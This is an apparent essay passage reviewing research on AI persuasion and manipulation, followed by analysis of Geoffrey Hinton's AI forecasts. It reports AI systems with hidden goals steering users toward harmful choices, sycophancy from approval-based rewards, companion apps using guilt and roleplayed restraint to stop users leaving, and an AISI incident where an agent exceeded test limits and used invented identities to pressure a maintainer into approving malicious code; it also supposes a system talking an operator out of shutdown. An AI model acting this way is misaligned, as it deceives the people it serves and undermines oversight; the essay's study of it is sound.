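Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to use facts and evidence produced 10.6. To find out why, they counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of checkable claims, or *information density*, accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 percent among the models that companies had post-trained themselves.

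Claims became less accurate as their density rose. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of claims overall as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. It may have continued making claims after using up the good evidence.

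The falsehoods probably did not cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large model to make up information, it made more false claims than a model given the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive.

### Debate champions and canvassers

If the amount of information matters this much, a machine that writes hundreds of words in a second should be more persuasive than even an expert. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three measured attitudes.

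| Persuaders | Selection or preparation | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Best of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 hours more | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instruction to provide information | About 13 |

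All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, where they practiced against the AI system, looked up how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and saw what the system would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. No individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the average for the AI systems.

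The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to about the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the systems made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and were exactly as persuasive as the debaters.

Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from writing speed. The chat software may have exaggerated this advantage, because it stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. An experienced campaigner with ready-made replies might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not test speech, where listening speed limits both sides.

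For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Each participant exchanged messages with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Canvassers are more used to talking than typing, so they might have done better in person.

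### Facts or cunning?

Hinton was right that AI systems would become very persuasive, and in written conversation they already do better than the experts in these trials. But he expected them to use skills learned from novels and Machiavelli, and the most effective method for changing attitudes was closer to making a well-prepared case from facts. The models learned those facts from human text too, though evidence about a topic like tax policy probably didn't come from stories about manipulation.

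In the 2025 study, telling models to use either of two methods that depend on understanding the listener was less effective than simply telling them to be persuasive. One method was to present an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values. The other was deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out a person's experiences and feelings. These results agree with Moore and colleagues' finding that o3 could persuade people without planning around what they thought.

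Hinton's claim about emotional skill has a little more support. Participants in the donation experiment rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on nearly everything else, perhaps because it had convinced them.

Information also seems less important when the aim is to make people act, which is what Hinton means when he says AI systems can get us to pull levers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required a name and email address. Conversations with AI systems raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

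The models and instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, providing information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would sign had an effect of 21.2 points, and a model that could combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

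The more effective strategies are familiar sales techniques that a model could have learned from human text. But the researchers described them in the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would think of them itself. The differences between strategies were also small. A brief conversation with a stranger is a poor test of the slow manipulation found in novels, where a con man may spend months winning a widower's trust.

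Presenting many facts can also be manipulative, depending on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to this listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The listener is still judging the arguments in the first two cases, but in the third she relies on their number instead, which comes close to manipulation. The data can't show which explanation is right, but participants did not seem to be checking the claims. False claims were associated with as much persuasion as true ones, and people whose AI partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think it had lied.

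### Trials of manipulation itself

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave GPT-4o a hidden goal that conflicted with the user's interests. The 233 participants considered made-up situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might be cheap to buy but require a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. The manipulative version earned points for steering people toward a particular harmful option, while a neutral version tried to help.

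After talking to the manipulative version, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of the financial cases and 42 percent of the emotional ones. With the neutral version, they did so in 28 or 36 percent of the financial cases (Sabour and colleagues give the lower figure in their results and the higher one in their summary) and 13 percent of the emotional ones. More than 85 percent of participants described the manipulative version as helpful, and few mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

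A third version of GPT-4o had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as guilt and false urgency. It did no better than the version without the list. Most of the harm therefore came from giving the system a hidden goal that conflicted with the user's. The participants, though, were role-playing users in an invented situation, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. The products had no brand names, so participants had little to rely on except short descriptions and the AI system's advice.

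*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of trials, in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a covert goal of promoting one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false promises. In another, they gave it the same goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that favored one side.

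In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30 percent of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 9 percent when it didn't. But the instructions usually made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. The exceptions were the investment task, where the model with manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs more often, and the supplement task, where it changed more people's preferences.

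Some tactics may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it spoke ill of other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

The model was most effective in the investment task and least effective in the supplement task. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so a trial in one setting does not reliably predict results in another.

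Comparing conversations with cards also can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because some of Gemini's advantage probably came from the conversational format. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

In both trials, a system with a hidden goal influenced people about as well with ordinary arguments as with a list of tricks. This makes the danger harder to detect, because a warning about flattery, guilt or urgency wouldn't protect someone from plausible advice that serves another party's interests.

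### What persuasion costs the person persuaded

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University point out that participants in many persuasion studies lose nothing by agreeing with the AI system. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that people often give to charity willingly, so even persuading a participant to donate is weak evidence that an AI system can get people to act against their interests.

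The donation experiment is only a partial answer. Claude was better than trained people at getting participants to give up real money, but each gave up at most £1, for a good cause.

The quiz is a better test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, because every wrong answer cost participants money, and Claude still reduced their correct answers from 70 to 55 percent. Like most victims of fraud, the participants didn't know they were acting against their interests. However, the human advisers in the quiz were ordinary people, and no trial described here compares AI systems with expert persuaders at getting people to do something that would seriously harm them. Researchers may never run one, because they can't ethically cause participants serious harm, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, so evidence about high stakes will have to come mainly from cases outside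 the laboratory.

Another objection is that the researchers paid people for their attention. The attitude conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend on a political message from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique. This limits what a campaign could achieve by messaging strangers. A much-criticized experiment on Reddit did, however, try AI persuasion on people who had not volunteered for a study. The objection is weaker for a chatbot that people consult every day, because it already has their attention.

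The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their attitude experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

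A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. Repeated conversations might, but the researchers did not test them. A fading effect matters less when the aim is one irreversible act. If a system persuaded an operator not to switch it off, the effect would only have to last until the system had copied itself elsewhere. But the operator would have much stronger reasons to refuse than someone deciding what to do with a £1 bonus.

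Participants heard only one case before they gave their answer, so the debaters and the AI systems never argued against each other in front of the same listener. In ordinary life, people also hear from the other side. In an election, both parties could use equally persuasive systems, and much of the effect might cancel out. An operator deciding whether to switch off a system could ask a colleague or a second AI system to argue for switching it off.

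## Manipulation observed outside the laboratory

Volunteers in a persuasion trial know that researchers are studying them, and ethics rules limit what they can lose. Outside the laboratory, people can lose money, friends or control of their software, and they often don't know that an AI system is trying to influence them.

Field cases are harder to interpret than laboratory experiments. They seldom include a control group or a *base rate*, the share of comparable occasions on which something happens. Ten reported incidents may come from a hundred conversations or from a hundred million. Outsiders usually can't see the instructions and training behind a message, so they have to guess at its cause. The cause matters for Hinton's argument because a person who uses AI to deceive others poses a different danger from a system that resorts to deception by itself.

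### Invented lives on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a *delta*. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written replies without telling the users or moderators.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system, randomly assigned to posts. The generic version used only the post. The personalized version also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version was GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked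 the chosen reply for harmful content, and the system posted it after a random delay of around 15 minutes.

Personalized replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent, and replies from the third version 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for replies written by people. Only about 2 percent of experienced users, those with at least 30 deltas, had a better record than the personalized version.

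The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study, because the study randomly assigned only the AI versions. People choose which posts to answer, and many presumably write one quick reply, whereas the system posted the best of 16. The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had later deleted them, and these may have had a higher or lower success rate. A poster gives up nothing by awarding a delta, and the draft describes no follow-up to check whether posters kept their new views. The comparison between AI versions is sounder. The one-point gap between personalized and generic replies could easily be chance, which fits the small effect of personal information in the British trials.

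The accounts also lied about who they were. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team, which runs the forum, listed personas that included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, in 43 percent of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent.

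This was deception as well as persuasion, but the researchers had built the system to persuade, and they reviewed its comments. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, at least some of the models had instructions to disregard ethical implications. The draft mentions no instruction to invent identities. The models may have invented them because people who claim authority on the forum usually cite their own experience. It is unknown whether the false identities made the replies more convincing, because the experiment did not vary them.

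According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments, although Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Swissinfo reported that a university ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible. The moderators complained that the team had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalized ones without consulting the committee.

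The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Critics quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) disagreed. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university said the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish. Most objections concerned consent, though the moderators also questioned the study's design. The figures remain in an unpublished draft.

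### Campaigns that few people noticed

A government or political party could use the same method without any ethics review. However, the campaigns that companies have caught seem to have had little reach. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for "deceptive activity". They say such campaigns produced comments and fake personas but failed to attract much of an audience.

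The Zurich accounts had an easier task, because people on Change My View ask for counterarguments and read them. A political message from a stranger first has to get someone's attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues also suspected that this was the main obstacle. But a company's report covers only the campaigns the company finds, so it would omit any that changed opinions without being noticed. The 2024 cases also predate the models that outperformed champion debaters, so they give little indication of what a campaign could achieve now.

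### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

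This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of being right or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20 percent of the total reward, the candid reply earns more, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply earns more, 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering without anyone having asked for it.

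Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case resembles the experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, but it involved real users of a real product. The company wanted to please its customers, and training turned that aim into flattery the company didn't want. There is no sign that the model had a further purpose. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, and the company did not publish a test that removed the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared.

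It is unclear how much the flattery influenced users, because OpenAI did not report how many people acted on the model's encouragement. Users in the small test liked the model better, and their approval clearly influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update.

### Apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people use them longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, people had said goodbye 12 to 23 percent of the time.

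The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies. Manipulative replies included guilt, hints of something the user would miss, and roleplay in which the character physically held the user back. These replies made up 59 percent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

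No person had received these replies, so De Freitas and colleagues measured their effect separately. They paid 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or continue. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

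| Jessie's reply | Further messages from the user | Further time, in seconds | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, in roleplay | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about leaving without answering | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
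| Plea not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The most effective one worked through curiosity, and people objected to it least. Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Some replied in anger, and others out of politeness, even after the character had grabbed them by the arm.

De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased up to 14-fold, but from a very low baseline, since hardly anyone wrote another message after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. Among a sample of participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so the replies delayed their departure but mostly didn't change their minds. This is a very mild version of what Hinton warns about, that a system could talk people out of switching it off, and these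 people had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find it harder to leave, but the experiments did not test that.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, intended the replies to keep users from leaving. The apps' makers have a financial motive, and Flourish produced no such replies, which shows that a companion app can do without them. But PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carry advertisements, and their rates of such replies ranged from 13.5 to 59 percent, so the business model doesn't fully explain the behavior. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies result from training for engagement, developers' instructions or something else. Character.ai's users write many of its characters, and some may have made one possessive on purpose. A model could also have learned from romantic fiction how a clingy lover behaves when a partner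 leaves, as Hinton's account would suggest.

### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had tried to manipulate someone although nobody had asked it to. AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. One agent invented identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

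AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total number of runs, which is unusual for a field case. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 9 of its 43 runs. But one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left online. The rate also applies only to these unusually permissive conditions. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

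The evaluators told the agent to solve the challenge, and it came up with the deception itself. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of persistence at a difficult task. Errors in the instructions made some runs harder by implying that no solution existed within the rules, but in other runs the agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. No one had told them to deceive people or forbidden it. Unlike the OpenAI agents that messaged one another, this agent tried to influence a human. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real and when it took them for part of a fictional test.

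### Intentions without malice

At a conference in Las Vegas that August, Hinton called the summer's incidents "somewhat scary", Egan reports, and attributed them to systems getting smarter. He doesn't believe people will be able to keep control of such systems simply by outthinking them. Goertzel, who had called the agents amoral, said the ones that broke out of their test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI "didn't know they're cheating".

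AISI's explanation fits Goertzel's view that the agents were only trying to complete their goals. It offers less support for the idea that they don't know when they are breaking the rules, because AISI has not settled what the agent understood. An agent that knew a person would object but gave the objection no weight would still be amoral.

The incident also fits Hinton's argument about subgoals. The agent needed a person's approval to make progress, so it tried to manipulate him into giving it. But the approval was for a particular task, and nothing in the report suggests that the agent sought lasting control, which is the larger danger Hinton has in mind.

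The figures also don't show that intelligence was the cause. Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the actions, but it differs from the other models in training as well as ability, and a single agent took most of those actions.

On the panel in Las Vegas, Hinton said that defenders have to stop every cyberattack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The same is true of attempts to deceive the people who maintain software. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Copies of an agent could approach a thousand maintainers at once, and one maintainer might approve the code without reading it.

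## Forecasts of when machines will surpass people, and the reasons given

Hinton has predicted when machines will overtake people, and he has changed his dates several times since 2023. His comparison of digital and biological intelligence doesn't imply any date.

Hinton dropped his old estimate in May 2023, in an interview with the *New York Times* and a post on X. A year later he gave even odds, in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). Fortune and CNN reported his two 2025 forecasts, and Stellar Moments summarizes one he gave the BBC in January 2026. In October he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture, which News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) covered. His October figure comes from the headline of Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026), so the wording may be the newspaper's. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports what he told another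 Austrian newspaper in November.

| Date | Hinton's forecast | What would arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 30 to 50 years, or longer | AI smarter than people | *New York Times* |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Digital intelligence that overtakes people | Post on X |
| June 2024 | "50-50 chance" within 20 years | AI more intelligent than people | BNN Bloomberg |
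| April 2025 | Possibly 10 years or less | Artificial general intelligence | Fortune |
| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years, possibly a few | Artificial general intelligence | CNN |
| January 2026 | About 10 years | Superintelligence | Stellar Moments |
| May 2026 | Within 10 years | AI better than the best mathematicians | Lichtenberg |
| May 2026 | Perhaps within 20 years | AI on Einstein's level | Lichtenberg |
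| October 2026 | 10 years | Superintelligence | Kronen Zeitung |
| November 2026 | Within his lifetime (he was 78) | Superintelligence | Heute |

In 2025 Hinton put artificial general intelligence (AGI) ten years away, and in 2026 he put superintelligence ten years away. AGI usually means a system with roughly human abilities across the board, so it could arrive well before superintelligence as most researchers use the term. But Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that superintelligence "means smarter than people", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. If he always uses the word that way, the two forecasts may be almost the same. If he means what most researchers mean, he brought the date forward a great deal in nine months.

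His numbers are also less precise than they appear. If the chance is the same every year, even odds within 20 years means 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. If he again meant even odds when he said ten years or less in April 2025, the implied yearly chance had doubled to 6.7 percent in ten months. By August he was back to 5 to 20 years. These swings suggest that he has a rough guess and phrases it differently from one interview to the next. His forecast for his own lifetime fits the same guess, since a man of 78 can expect to live about another ten years.

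### Bigger models and the last ten years

In 2024 Hinton based his forecast on model size. GPT-4 was bigger than GPT-3 and answered questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so he concluded that models would get more intelligent "just by making them bigger". He also expected scientific breakthroughs.

Size does help, but with diminishing returns. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

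error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With 10 trillion tokens, going from 100 billion weights to a trillion lowers the error from about 1.86 to 1.82. Increasing N and D cannot lower the error below 1.69, which comes from the part of the text that nobody could predict. A small drop in error can accompany a large gain in what a model can do, and the researchers fitted the formula to much smaller models than today's. The formula doesn't identify the error at which a model would overtake people, so the gains from size support Hinton's view that machines are heading towards surpassing people, but not his forecast of when.

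His expectation of breakthroughs has held up well, though nobody can predict when the next one will come. Three months after the interview, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and much of the progress since then has come from this kind of training.

In the BBC interview, he instead based his argument on the past decade's progress. Ten years ago, he said, people, himself included, would have laughed at the idea of an AI that could answer any question like "a not very good expert". He argued that if the next ten years bring only as much progress as the last ten, the result will seem crazy by today's standards.

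This is a reasonable argument against anyone who calls his forecast absurd, but it is incomplete as a basis for a date, because the last decade's progress depended on inputs that grew very fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing at least fourfold a year, which multiplies it by about a million over ten years. Developers are unlikely to multiply it by another million by 2036, so even keeping the same pace of progress would require better algorithms to make up much of the difference. Better algorithms may do this, and AI systems may help find them, but that is a further assumption.

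### Learning from contradictions

A shortage of text could also slow progress. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Hinton responds to this worry by claiming that models can improve by resolving contradictions among their own beliefs.

He compares the process with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as Lichtenberg reports. AlphaGo began by imitating expert moves and far surpassed human players once it learned from games against itself. But each of those games ended in a win or a loss under the rules of Go, so AlphaGo always had a reliable external signal. A model that finds a contradiction among its beliefs often has no such signal.

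Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of the idea in *TTRL*. A model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answer it gave most often, so the model learns from disagreements among its own attempts. The method more than doubled a small model's score on a hard mathematics competition without using an answer key.

Training a model on the majority of its own answers can make it more accurate or reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority of nine attempts will be right 73 percent of the time, so the training will tend to improve the model. If the model picks the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right 27 percent of the time, and the training will tend to reinforce the wrong answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat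 and colleagues continued this kind of training for longer. The model's scores rose at first but later collapsed, because it had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right.

Hinton has in mind something more sophisticated than a vote, and in mathematics a computer can check the result. On the morning of his talk in May, he was delighted that an AI had proved a theorem of Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. His forecast that AI will outdo the best mathematicians within a decade depends only on areas where results can be checked.

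Einstein is a harder case. Special relativity began with a contradiction between the mechanics of moving bodies and the theory of light, so Hinton could cite it as an example of what he means. But physicists had other ways to remove the contradiction and needed experiments to choose between them. An AI on Einstein's level could probably propose the theory by reasoning alone, but not confirm it. Hinton's forecast for this is 20 years instead of 10, and he hedges it more.

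### Radiologists, chatbots and fog

Hinton's best-known forecast dates from 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that a machine could get far more experience than any doctor, and he now makes a similar argument about intelligence in general.

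Five years later, radiologists were still reading the scans. The *New York Times* reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In the BBC interview he said he had been off by "a factor of two or so, maybe even a factor of three", and that AI was now beginning to read the scans.

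Multiplying five years by two to three gives 10 to 15 years, or 2026 to 2031. The same correction would turn a forecast of ten years to superintelligence into 20 to 30. One forecast is too little evidence to justify that correction, but it shows where the reasoning behind such forecasts can go wrong. A system can match doctors on a set of images years before hospitals change how they work, and radiologists do more than look at images.

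His other big error was to underestimate how soon machines would gain general ability. Until 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 years off, and chatbots arrived long before he expected anything like them. Since his forecast about one profession was too early, his record gives no clear reason to move his current dates in either direction.

Hinton says that nobody can see so far ahead. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, he compares predicting the future to looking into fog, where the next year or two are clear and nothing beyond them is visible. He told reporters in August that nobody "really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years, according to Egan. Compounding growth is also hard to forecast far ahead. If one forecaster thinks that some ability doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every seven, their forecasts differ by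 a factor of 2.4 after one year and by a factor of more than 7,000 after ten.

Such uncertainty about the future is hard to reconcile with a date ten years off, unless the date is only the middle of a very wide range. Read that way, the date still serves his purpose of persuading governments to prepare, but it is too imprecise to rely on much as a forecast.

One of his recent forecasts falls within the period he claims he can foresee. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reports that he told the *Guardian* an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would happen by the end of 2027. His examples were an attack that causes a massive power cut and an incident that paralyzes the financial system for a week. If nothing similar has happened by January 2028, this plainly stated forecast will have been wrong.

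### Huang, Li and the bus

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's forecasts on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He gave Hinton's advice about radiologists as his example, according to Dina (2026), *'Don't ship the product'*.

The radiologists are a fair example, but Huang was mainly objecting to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, rather than to a predicted date. He called the estimate "not grounded on science" and said that such forecasts do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

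Hinton largely concedes that the number isn't scientific. He had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", and he called this one a gut feeling in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports his reply that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, which he says counts against Huang's confidence too. He told the *Guardian* that a person who heard that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing would not get on it, and that the point of giving numbers is to convey that the risk is serious.

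The bus analogy shows why a rough number can be enough for a decision, but it isn't evidence that 10 percent is about right. With a real bus, someone could check the figure by counting earlier crashes.

Huang has forecast that there is no chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. He and Hinton disagree less about this than their exchange suggests, because Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent covers about 30 years. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, it comes to between 1.4 and 2.9 percent by 2030. It would be lower still if the danger begins only with superintelligence and superintelligence is ten years away.

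Hinton also points out that Huang wants to sell more chips. That is a reason to check Huang's claims, but not to think them false. Financial interests don't all favor the same forecast, since a company seeking investors may gain from the belief that superintelligence is close.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who leads the company World Labs, shared a panel with Hinton in Las Vegas in August. She objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", and added that talk of utopia didn't help either. In these remarks she criticized the tone of the debate without disputing any of Hinton's dates. She called AI a powerful tool that does harm in the wrong hands. That places the danger in the people who use AI, while Hinton expects systems that pursue aims of their own.

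LeCun and Marcus dispute the timing. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he still thinks language models are "not a viable path" to it because a system needs a model of the physical world. The lower end of his range is close to Hinton's ten years, and LeCun and Hinton disagree more about what counts as progress than about timing. If LeCun is right, a chart of how fast language models are improving measures progress in an approach that won't reach human-level AI.

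In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. In 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Judges would have to decide some of these, but Marcus has at least specified what would prove him wrong, which Hinton has not done for "smarter than people".

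### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

METR tries to replace such guesses with a measurement. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

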